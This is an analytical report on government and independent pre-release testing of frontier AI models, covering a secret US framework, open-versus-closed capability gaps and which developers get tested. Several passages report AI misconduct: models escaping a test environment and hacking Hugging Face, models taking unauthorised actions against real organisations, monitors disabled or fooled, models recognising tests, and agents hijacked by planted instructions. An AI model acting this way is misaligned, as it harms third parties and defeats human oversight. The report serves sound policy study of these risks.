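Axios's sources for *Scoop* said the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The order doesn't distinguish between open and closed models, so officials seem to have added the closed-source condition while writing the framework. The framework also reportedly rules out interpreting any part of it as a restriction on open models after their release.

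During the 30-day review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees could use it and detailed logs of who did. Officials from several parts of the government would share the review. The officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the one they meant to release. Further training can change an early version a great deal, so testing a later one makes the results more relevant to what customers will get, but it also means testing starts late.

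Nobody at the meetings got a clear definition of "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), drawing on reports in the American press, noted that developers and the White House might interpret "state-of-the-art" differently, although models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would very likely qualify. The vagueness matters most to companies just below the leaders, which can't tell whether to prepare for a review. Fortune (2026) found that even companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model voluntarily.

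#### The refusal to publish

The White House decided to give details of its AI framework only to participating companies (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The non-profit Protect Democracy requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). In its complaint (*Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint*, 2026), the group argued that the matter was urgent because new frontier models were already going through the review.

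On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, 60 pages in all. It had to supply an index, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes. The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another 28 records are messages to AI companies, dated from 25 June to 17 September, naming the trusted partners cleared to receive a covered model before release. These messages are good evidence that officials started using the scheme about five weeks before they finished writing it. The index does not identify the companies or the models.

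In its letter, the government claimed that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". It also treated the partners' names as confidential because they came from the companies' own customer lists. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but saw none for hiding how the programme works (Mitchell, *SCOOP*, 2026). His distinction seems right. A developer that knew the test tasks could train a model on them, but knowing the definition of a covered model would mainly tell it whether the scheme applied to its model.

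Secrecy also prevents outsiders from working out the scheme's coverage. When a closed American model is released without any government test result, they can't tell whether the NSA judged it below the threshold, the developer declined to submit it, or officials tested it and had no objection.

#### Whether open models have been added

Officials told companies at the August meetings that they were considering adding open-weight models, according to Mitchell. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include them once they reached frontier-level capabilities. As of early December 2026, the White House does not appear to have announced this change. It could have made it privately, since the text is secret.

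Such a change might have little effect, depending on how officials define the frontier. If they compare each open model with the best closed model of the day, open models that stay a few months behind will never qualify, however dangerous they become. If they set a fixed level of hacking ability instead, open models will reach it a few months after closed ones do. The reported phrase "state-of-the-art" suggests that officials would compare models with the current best.

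### UK AISI's measurement of the gap

The lag between open and closed models therefore matters, and UK AISI's July 2026 comparison is the most careful public estimate of it for hacking. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 trailed closed models by four months and V4 Pro by five. Eighteen of the tasks were suitable for a technical person with little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and 8 for an expert with at least ten years' experience. UK AISI allowed up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

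GLM-5.2 matched both OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and Opus 4.6 at all four levels. UK AISI got the same matches when it repeated the comparison with its full set of 96 tasks and a limit of 50 million tokens per task. This is reassuring because a small token budget can hide differences between models. In the institute's internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

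Open models fell further behind in long simulated attacks than on short tasks. In the 32-step network attack, where each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, GLM-5.2's lag grew to almost seven months. The institute's headline figure of four to seven months combines the short tasks and the long attacks. It fits GLM-5.2 well but understates the lag of V4 Pro, which was more than seven months behind in the long attack.

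Irregular, the security company that later tested GLM-5.3, found a similar weakness in GLM-5.2. In Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the model solved none of the long attack scenarios, although it often completed the reconnaissance or an early break-in before failing. The weakness may not have lasted long, since GLM-5.3 completed a few such attacks only months later.

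UK AISI measured the gap between release dates, which is the right choice for estimating how long defenders have between the release of a closed model and the release of an open equivalent. But the developer had the closed model before releasing it, so the time from when a company first has an ability to when anyone can download a model that has it is longer than four to seven months, by an amount that outsiders usually don't know.

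### Kimi K3, tested before its weights came out

Moonshot AI opened its Kimi K3 service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) published a joint assessment on 23 July, four days before the weights were due. They updated it on 12 August, so some of the figures below may not have been public in July.

Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. The benchmark's 41 tasks all concern the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 did not reach the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice on the target, in any task. The most cyber-capable models did so in 20 tasks on average. If the tasks were a random sample of similar flaws, zero successes in 41 would still be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 7%.

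In the 32-step network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the attack in one of its ten runs, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. Occasional success matters more than the average to an attacker who can try again. If the true success rate is one in ten, ten attempts would have about a 65% chance of producing at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). But the simulated network had no active defenders, and its builders had deliberately included a path to the target, so an attacker's chances against a well-run company would be lower.

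The two institutes based Kimi K3's overall cyber score on ExploitBench alone. They attributed their narrow choice of tests to how Moonshot hosted the model but gave no details. In general, evaluators are reluctant to use their private tasks when testing through a developer's service, because the developer may see them. They can avoid this by running the weights on their own machines once they are released, but by then everyone else has the weights too.

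Neither institute could have stopped Moonshot from publishing. A worse result might have persuaded the company to wait, as Z.ai did for two weeks with GLM-5.3, and would at least have given defenders a few days' notice. Testing before publication was possible only because Moonshot chose to open its service first. Evaluators without an invitation had no such chance with GLM-5.2.

### SaferAI's test of GLM-5.2 and the effect of refusals

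The comparisons so far mostly concern capabilities, but SaferAI also looked at refusals. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which relays a TechCrunch report, SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks and none of the biology tasks that could serve either research or harm. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it.

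This result sounds worse than CAISI's mixed findings on the same model, but the choice of tasks probably explains the difference, since GLM-5.2 never refused CAISI's exploit-building tasks either. UK AISI found something similar with V4 Pro, which occasionally refused a task but complied after a few more attempts.

SaferAI's trouble with Opus 4.7 also shows how much an evaluator of a closed model can depend on the developer. When a model refuses a tester's requests, that is a good sign for its safeguards, but the tester can't measure its ability. UK AISI and CAISI could compare Kimi K3 with the full abilities of American models because they tested the American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, which an ordinary customer cannot do. A non-profit may need the developer's cooperation to measure a closed model's hacking ability, though it can test an open-weight model without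 help.

Closed models are not always well protected. The Next Web also reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's refusals on many subjects, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But once xAI and Google know about a jailbreak, they can block it for all their customers, while Z.ai can do this only on its own service.

### Whether it makes sense to leave open models out

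Defenders of the framework often argue that a voluntary scheme could never have reached the Chinese companies that make most of the leading open models. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, a lobbying firm, made this point about Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. He said that restricting the use of Chinese models was a separate fight over access and procurement.

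Hoefer is surely right that Moonshot would not hand an unreleased model to the NSA, but this doesn't explain why the framework leaves out American open models. Nvidia, a leading developer of them, could take part on the same terms as OpenAI. A voluntary scheme that accepted open models would impose no duty on anyone, and it would let an American company learn of a serious problem in time to hold back the weights.

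Testing closed models may also give defenders enough warning about open ones. If open models trail by four to seven months, defenders can estimate roughly when a dangerous ability found in a closed model will appear in one that anyone can download. In April 2026, UK AISI recorded some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen, in Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The measured gap implies that an open model would match them between August and November. UK AISI warned against relying on such a forecast because its measurements of the gap predate those jumps.

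The forecast was fairly accurate in one respect. In August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits, though not at hacking in general. Kimi K3, released a month earlier, completed no ExploitBench tasks. Someone who had tested only closed models would have had a good idea of when to expect an open model as strong as GLM-5.3, but would not have known which developer would produce it or how easily its safeguards would fail.

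A government test before release adds little to this warning. Up to 30 days' early access would lengthen a four-month warning to five months at most, and only for those who learned the result. Most of the warning comes from the slower progress of open models, and anyone can get that part by testing closed models on the day they go on sale.

The strongest reason to test open models before release is that nobody can recall them afterwards. Suppose testers find a serious weakness in a model's safeguards 22 days after release. If the model is closed and the developer fixes it within another week, attackers have had about a month to exploit the weakness, whereas they can exploit it in an open model for as long as anyone keeps a copy. Finding it a month before release would spare the closed model's users about a month of exposure, but could prevent indefinite exposure from the open model. A forecast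 based on closed models can help defenders prepare for an open model, but it cannot establish whether that particular model is safe to publish.

The newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported that GLM-5.3 had made large gains on ExploitBench, but it also cited Kimi K3's failure to run code on any of the benchmark's targets as a sign that alarm about open models might exceed the threat.

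Open models also help defenders. When Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download, investigated a break-in to its systems in July 2026, it first tried Claude Opus and Fable, but their safeguards blocked much of the work. It then made progress with a version of GLM-5.2, according to Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026). The commentary also argues that open models are easier to evaluate because anyone can examine them. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos thinks their defensive value is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can.

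These benefits are a good reason not to ban open models, but a much weaker reason not to test them before release, since a model that passes can still come out a few weeks later. The burden of the delay falls on a developer that has agreed to it.

### Models with few or no outside users

Two OpenAI models carried out the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI said the models, which were among its most advanced, had escaped from a closed testing environment. They were attempting ExploitGym, the set of attack-building tasks on which Z.ai later reported GLM-5.3's results. According to Mitchell, Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, an average of nearly 150 an hour over the five days. Around the same time, Anthropic disclosed that its AI tools had breached other companies' systems.

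In the OpenAI incident, the models did the damage while their developer was measuring how dangerous they were, without any customer misusing them. A government review in the last 30 days before release would not have affected the incident unless it overlapped with the company's own tests. The framework's secure storage and access logs apply during the review, but by then a company may have been training, testing and using the model for months.

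Executive Order 14409 lets a developer ask about a model that is still under development. But the order gives the government access for a period before the developer passes the model to trusted partners. If a company never plans to pass the model to anyone, that period never begins, and the company could use the model indefinitely to write its software or run its experiments without a review.

Testing earlier would carry its own risk, because an unreleased model sent to more testers could escape from more places. Evaluators who want to measure a model's full hacking ability switch off its safeguards and give it tools, roughly as developers do in their own tests. They would need to contain the model at least as well as the developer does, and the July incident suggests that even a leading company can fail at this.

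A model available only to selected customers is slightly more visible. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations, which used it to find and fix flaws in their software, and to UK AISI. But evaluators without access could not repeat anyone's tests. The American framework may make this kind of release more common, because it provides for trusted partners to receive models early. The government's letter indicates that those partners come from the developers' customer lists. They have good reasons to find out whether a model is useful to them, but no evident duty to look for other dangers or to publish what they find.

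When a company keeps a model entirely internal, outsiders depend on what the company chooses to disclose. They know about the July break-in because it reached another company's systems and both companies then described it publicly. If the models had done something equally alarming on OpenAI's own network, outside bodies might not have heard about it.

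## Developers who agree to be tested, and those who do not

Outside the European Union, evaluators can test a model before release only if its developer agrees. A few large companies have standing agreements to allow this, so their models are tested earlier and more often than other developers' models.

### Government agreements since 2023

Google DeepMind has worked with UK AISI to test its most capable models since the institute opened in November 2023, according to *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025). Anthropic gave the institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet to test before the model's launch in June 2024. MeriTalk reported that the institute shared its results with its American counterpart.

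The American institute also arranged access, signing memoranda in August 2024 with Anthropic and OpenAI that promised access to "major new models" before and after release (NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* outlines the terms). Before the end of the year, the two institutes had jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

The next American agreements came twenty months later, on 5 May 2026, when CAISI announced that it had signed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI and had renegotiated its earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had announced agreements before that date, so they probably supplied most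 of the unreleased models.

That left Meta as the only major American developer without an agreement. The Trump administration was pressing the company by email, and Meta said it hoped to sign soon, according to Reuters' *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise* (2026), which relayed a New York Times report from June. Meta did attend the August meeting about the White House's secret framework, and the companies there agreed to take part, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026). But the framework is separate from CAISI's agreements, so taking part in it does not mean Meta has signed one.

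### What the developer keeps control of

The 2024 American memoranda were not legally binding, as Jackson noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024). The British government's agreement with Google DeepMind, whose full text is public, isn't binding either. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), the company promises UK AISI "priority technical access" to its frontier models. The memorandum runs for 36 months, but it doesn't specify which models the institute will get, how long it may have each one, or whether it will get versions without safeguards. Google could therefore keep its promise by giving the institute a late version of one model for a week. The memorandum also has no terms on publishing test results.

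The American announcements leave similar gaps. NIST did not explain who decides whether a new model is "major", and before a launch the developer is usually the only party that knows which models could be tested. CAISI says developers "frequently" provide models with reduced or removed safeguards, so presumably they sometimes don't. The newer agreements allow testing in classified settings, with staff from other parts of government taking part.

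Some of the institutes' partnerships with developers are mainly for research. Microsoft signed agreements with both governments in May 2026. AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* describes joint work on methods for evaluating dangerous abilities and safeguards, and research on how chatbots behave with users in sensitive situations. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* adds that the agreements include testing the company's frontier models, but it mostly describes shared datasets and procedures. Neither text commits Microsoft to hand over any particular model before release. Being listed as a partner is therefore weak evidence that anyone outside the company has tested a developer's latest model.

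The developer may also end up telling the public what the testers found. In September 2025, after CAISI and UK AISI had looked for security problems in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, CAISI referred readers to the companies' blog posts for the improvements that followed. Readers could learn from the posts what the companies had fixed, but had no independent account of any problems that remained.

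The British memorandum with Google DeepMind raises a further difficulty because testing is only a small part of it. Google may also lend engineers to government departments, and will explore a version of its Gemini models for official use. When Fortune (2025) asked whether UK AISI could stay objective about a company that was now its research partner, Google DeepMind's William Isaac did not answer directly, but said the research agreement was separate from the company's other dealings with the institute and involved no payment. The memorandum also rules out any advantage for Google in government purchasing. These protections are useful, but the institute still depends on Google's goodwill for access to the company's unreleased models, and a harsh public report could reduce that goodwill.

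### How non-profit and commercial testers get their models

METR takes no payment for its evaluations and is funded by donations, though companies give it free access and computing credit. In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR lists its reports on particular models and marks whether the developer took part. There are 11 from 2025 and 2026. METR did eight in partnership with OpenAI or Anthropic, and the other three, on models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen series, without any company's involvement.

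Developers who partner with METR give it much more access and information than customers get. For METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI supplied the final model and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual restrictions. It also let METR read the model's unedited written reasoning and answered a questionnaire about the model's risks. In return, METR (2026) worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication. METR disclosed this at the top of the report, but readers can't know how the report would have differed without OpenAI's approval.

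METR obtained better terms for a larger exercise in February and March 2026. It asked Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for their most capable internal models, whether or not they planned to release them, and for private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not have made it very hard to shut down. The companies had no right to approve the report. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

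They could, however, remove their own private information from the report, or leave the exercise without METR announcing it. If a fifth company started and then withdrew, the public would not know. METR also acknowledged that it held back some unflattering claims it considered poorly supported and marginal to its conclusions, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It did both partly to protect its working relationships with them. METR was candid about these pressures, which other testers surely feel too.

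Sometimes a company's own employee proposes the test. An Anthropic employee started a project in which a METR researcher spent weeks on the company's internal systems trying to defeat the software that monitors its AI agents. According to METR's *Progress Report March* (2026), the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. A tester can also examine the developer's reasoning instead of the model. METR (2026) used private material from Anthropic to review the company's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research.

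Less is public about developers' arrangements with the other testers. Isaac and Larter write that Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode tested Google's Gemini 3, but give no terms or fees. Apollo also tested Meta's Muse Spark and found that the model often recognised when it was being tested, according to iClarified's *Meta Introduces 'Muse Spark' Next-Gen AI With Contemplating Mode* (2026). METR staff have contributed to AEF-1, a standard on the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations (METR, 2025). Readers could judge test results much better if testers routinely stated who proposed each test, who paid for it and who could veto the report.

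Developers have some good reasons to be careful about whom they let test their models, as two cases reported by Nolan show. During a cybersecurity test of Muse Spark 1.1, Irregular misconfigured the environment and the model got onto the internet, where it broke into another company's systems. UK AISI had a similar failure in July 2026, when it gave models internet access with some safeguards off. They took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

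Developers may soon pay for outside audits more often. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that in early December 2026 the White House published a promise by SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to hire external auditors by the end of the month. The promise is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. The auditors also might not run any new tests on models, since they could spend the whole engagement checking the company's procedures.

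### Which developers appear in published tests

The table gives a rough count of public, independent reports on each developer's models from January 2025 to late October 2026, based on METR's list and UK AISI's blog. Each METR report or UK AISI post counts once for every developer whose general-purpose model the evaluator tested and named in the title or summary. The count leaves out posts that don't name the models, such as one about seven models on simulated networks. It also leaves out system cards, the documents that developers publish with new models, because the developer decides which outside results to mention in them.

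| Developer | METR reports | UK AISI posts | Signed with CAISI by May 2026 | In METR's early 2026 exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 | 2 | yes | yes |
| Anthropic | 3 | 3 | yes | yes |
| Google | 0 | 0 | yes | yes |
| Microsoft | 0 | 0 | yes | no |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | yes | no |
| Meta | 0 | 0 | no | yes |
| DeepSeek | 3 | 1 | no | no |
| Alibaba | 1 | 0 | no | no |
| Moonshot AI | 0 | 1 | no | no |
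| Z.ai | 0 | 1 | no | no |

The count includes 18 reports and posts, three of which cover two developers each (two from METR and one from UK AISI). OpenAI or Anthropic appears in 13 of the 18, and the other five cover Chinese developers. CAISI's assessments would not add the missing American developers, since all those it published on named models in this period concern Chinese models.

Consent explains much of this pattern. OpenAI and Anthropic were the first to sign agreements with the American institute and have cooperated with METR for years. The Chinese models were open-weight or already on sale, so testers did not need the developers' consent. Google, Microsoft, xAI and Meta have closed models, and the same testers have published few or no reports on them.

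A developer with a zero in the table may still have had its models tested. Google is the clearest example. UK AISI has been testing its models since 2023, but the institute's blog summaries from 2025 and 2026 don't name any of them. The institute may have found nothing worth reporting, or it may have agreed to keep the results private. The public memorandum doesn't show which.

#### Tested models and used models

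The number of tests a developer's models receive is a poor guide to how many people use them. Google and Meta put their models into search and messaging services with billions of users, yet neither has a report in the count. These are probably the two largest gaps in the table by number of people affected.

The match is harder to judge for models that programmers and companies choose for themselves. Lower prices probably draw users to models that have had fewer tests. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Artificial Analysis scored GLM-5.3 at 60 on its general index and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 63, but that GLM-5.3 cost $0.68 per task to run, compared with $2.34 for Claude Opus 5. That difference gives a company with thousands of routine tasks a reason to choose GLM-5.3.

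Two public measures could help evaluators follow such choices, though both have serious limits. OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many developers' models, can count the text each model handles, but not what people type into ChatGPT or Meta's own apps. Hugging Face counts downloads of open-weight models, but one download may serve a single hobbyist or a company with a million customers, and automated systems may download the same model repeatedly. Still, a model that rises quickly on either measure and has no independent report is a reasonable candidate for at least a cheap automated test.

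### Developers and models outside the agreements

A developer's refusal is only one reason a model goes untested, and the developer is often refusing only one tester. While Meta had no agreement with the American government, it gave METR its best internal models, and Apollo tested Muse Spark. METR also says it has piloted risk assessments with Amazon, although the count includes no Amazon models. If a company turns an evaluator away, the evaluator can still test the model as an ordinary customer once the model is on sale.

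Smaller laboratories, by contrast, complain that they were left out. A source told Nolan that only a handful of companies were present when officials explained the August framework. Smaller and open-source developers fear that customers will come to prefer models that look "government-approved", and that only the large closed-model companies will have them. Some observers noted, however, that companies left out of the reviews face fewer obstacles and may catch up faster.

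Both effects are plausible, and which one matters more probably depends on the customer. A bank or hospital may well want evidence of a government test, while a programmer choosing a coding model may not care. The complaint matters for coverage because it concerns developers who might willingly submit a model. An evaluator with limited staff can't test everyone who asks, but it could publish the conditions for applying. A small developer with an unusually dangerous model would then at least have a way to offer it for testing.

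Some models appear without a developer's name. "Ox Alpha" quickly became popular on OpenRouter and other platforms before Z.ai confirmed that it was GLM-5.3 Flash. According to the newsletter article, Flash has less than half as many weights as GLM-5.3, so results for the larger model are only a rough guide to the smaller one.

An evaluator could have tested Ox Alpha like any other customer. But it would not have known whom to ask about the training or whom to warn about a dangerous result, and it would have had to send its test questions to an unknown company. It also could not have known that Z.ai would release the weights after confirming the model's identity, under a licence that lets anyone alter and reuse them. The anonymous period was therefore outsiders' best opportunity to test the model while the developer could still withhold the weights, but they had little reason to prioritise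 it.

Agreements with named developers can't cover anonymous models. OpenRouter presumably knows who supplies an anonymous model, so an evaluator could ask it to pass messages to the developer without revealing the developer's name. Evaluators could also run a short set of public hacking and biology questions on any anonymous model that becomes popular, and hold back their private questions until they know who supplies it.

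### How much of the risk a few companies hold

The best defence of concentrating on a few developers is that the worst dangers come from the most capable models, and few companies have those. This argument is strongest for dangers inside the companies, because an AI agent that escapes its developer's control can do the most damage if it is very capable and has access to the developer's own systems. For its exercise, METR asked four of the leading companies for their best internal models, which is a sensible use of a small staff. The exercise did not include xAI, whose Grok 4.6 scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's index, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol.

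For misuse by outsiders, the defence of testing only with developers' agreement works only for a while. In Z.ai's ExploitBench results, Mythos 5 scored 78.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 76.5%, well ahead of GLM-5.3, so someone who needs the best model for building attacks still has to get it from one of a few American companies. But on CyberGym, which tests finding flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, slightly ahead of Mythos 5 at 83.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 83.6%. If these figures are roughly right, agreements with American developers no longer cover all the leading models for finding flaws.

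Once several models are good enough to help with a particular crime, a criminal can pick the one with the weakest safeguards. Suppose six models could help with an attack, and testing has led the developers of five to block it reliably. Testers have covered 83% of the models, but a criminal who tries all six will still get help from the sixth. Open-weight models trail the leaders by four to seven months on hacking, so the protection from testing only the leaders may last about that long for each new ability.

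Some harms, such as those from bad medical advice or unhealthy attachment to a model, grow with the number of users. If the five tested models have 95% of the users, fixing those five could prevent most of this harm. Concentrating on large companies would then be a good policy, if the evaluator chose them by their number of users and tested for these harms. The agreements with CAISI are mainly about national security, and a model that passes every hacking and biology test can still harm a lonely teenager who becomes attached to it.

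The defence is weakest for crimes that don't need a frontier model. A fraudster who wants convincing messages or a cloned voice may prefer a cheap specialised model from a company that no government has approached. UK AISI has begun to look beyond the leading laboratories in this area. In February 2026 it announced a partnership with ElevenLabs, a synthetic-voice company, to study the risks of voice AI.

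## Nationality, and which results are published

Every model assessment that CAISI is known to have published since the start of 2025 is of a Chinese model. The need for developers' consent explains part of this, but the centre also has instructions to examine foreign systems.

### What the American centre has to look for

NIST's page about the centre lists two tasks that concern other countries' systems. One is to assess the capabilities of "U.S. and adversary" systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition. The other is to look for security vulnerabilities, backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers) and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems. The first task covers American and Chinese models alike, but the page lists no specific task of checking whether an American model has a backdoor or promotes a political line.

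The Trump administration had given a narrower instruction in July 2025. Its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) told CAISI to study frontier models from China for censorship and agreement with Chinese Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results "as appropriate". The same passage addresses political bias in the models that government agencies buy, most of them presumably American, through procurement guidelines rather than tests. It recommends that agencies buy only from developers whose systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias".

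### Six reports, all on Chinese models

NIST's list of the centre's news includes five of the six assessments below. It omits the one on Kimi K2 Thinking, so it may omit others too.

| Published | Model | Developer (country) | When CAISI tested it | What the report covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | DeepSeek (China) | After release | Ability, cost, security, political narratives, adoption |
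| 12 December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI (China) | After release | Ability, censorship, adoption |
| 1 May 2026 | V4 Pro | DeepSeek (China) | After release | Ability, cost |
| 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai (China) | After release | Ability, hacking, security, safeguards |
| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3 (with UK AISI) | Moonshot AI (China) | After the service opened, before the weights came out | Hacking |
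| 17 September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Z.ai (China) | After release | Hacking |

In late 2024, the centre and UK AISI published two joint reports on pre-release tests of American models, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Within a year, the centre was instead publishing tests of Chinese models conducted after their release.

#### DeepSeek, September 2025

In the first and broadest report, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. The performance gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model, V3.1.

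Commerce Secretary Lutnick said in the announcement that the report showed American AI "dominates". His claim is fair for hacking but exaggerated for some other subjects. In scores CAISI published that December, V3.1 was within a point of GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test (89.0% against 89.8%), and beat Opus 4 on both mathematics tests.

CAISI also tested how easily the models could be hijacked or jailbroken. Agents built on R1-0528, which CAISI considered DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow planted instructions than agents built on American frontier models. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

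Nationality may not be the main reason for these gaps. Three of the four American models were closed, so their developers could screen requests with filters outside the model, which a downloaded model doesn't include. The set-up can also favour closed models in CAISI's later report on GLM-5.2. All four American models in its safeguard and security tests were closed and had their developers' filters switched on, while CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and warned that Z.ai's service might give different results. Comparing Chinese and American open-weight models would have shown the effect of nationality more clearly. CAISI had gpt-oss available for this in 2025, but the announcement gives only a combined jailbreak figure for the American models.

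The political test was the one most closely tied to the Action Plan. CAISI ran it on both American and DeepSeek models, and DeepSeek's repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives. But the test covered only that party's claims, so an American model that slanted its answers in favour of its owner or the US government could still get an excellent score.

#### Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025

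Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025, and CAISI tested it the same month. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at its release, though only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1.

This time CAISI asked its political questions in four languages. It calculated the average share of Communist Party talking points that each model agreed with, and called the result a measure of censorship. As described, the score measures agreement more directly than refusal to answer, which is what many people mean by censorship. Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and very low in Spanish and Arabic, so testing only in English would have shown about a quarter of the effect seen in Chinese.

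CAISI had enlarged its set of questions since the DeepSeek report, so the scores in the two reports are not comparable. But it reran two DeepSeek models on the new set, and R1-0528 was about as censored in Chinese as Kimi K2 Thinking.

#### What the later reports leave out

None of CAISI's next three reports contains political results. The V4 Pro report covered ability and cost, the GLM-5.2 report added security and safeguards, and the Kimi K3 report covered only hacking. In August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick about the omission. He cited reports that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship, and asked whether it would test future Chinese models for either (Khanna, 2026).

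The key findings of the first five reports also don't mention any search for backdoors, which NIST's page names as something to look for in adversaries' systems. CAISI may have looked and found nothing, or kept the result classified. It may also have had no reliable method, since a well-made backdoor stays inactive until someone supplies the right trigger. Although the mandate has been a good guide to which country's models appear in public reports, since 2025 it hasn't reliably indicated what those reports cover.

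The reports also include findings favorable to Chinese models, so they aren't simply publicity for American companies. CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and it found GLM-5.2 more resistant to hijacking than other Chinese models.

### More than 40 evaluations

The table shows only what CAISI published, a small part of what it tested. When NIST put the total at "more than 40 such evaluations" in May 2026, CAISI had published only three of the reports in the table and the two from 2024. Even if all five are among the 40, at least 35 evaluations had no public report.

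The word "such" suggests an even wider gap. The sentence before it is about tests that the centre's agreements with developers make possible, and all the developers known to have signed are American. If "such" refers to those tests, the 40 don't include the evaluations in the reports on Chinese models. If CAISI also tested no Chinese models beyond those it reported on, about 93% of its evaluations by May 2026 (40 out of 43) would have been of American models, even though its reports since 2025 covered only Chinese ones.

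These figures are rough. NIST doesn't define what counts as one evaluation, so testing one model for hacking and then for biology might count as one or two. The DeepSeek report covers three models and could count as three. CAISI may also have tested Chinese models without publishing anything. But no reasonable way of counting would make the public reports a fair sample.

Developers that lend unreleased models may insist that the results stay private, which could explain much of the difference. OpenAI's gpt-oss helps test this explanation because it is American and anyone can download it. CAISI ran it on many of the same benchmarks as the Chinese models, but the public reports include it only as a comparison. This suggests that CAISI's mandate, as well as developers' consent, affects which results are published. But this is only one case, and CAISI may have been reluctant to publish a critical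 report on a company whose cooperation it needed for other models.

### The reported order to stop publishing

In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays the report, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials. It adds that CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies. There appears to be no public government document confirming the order.

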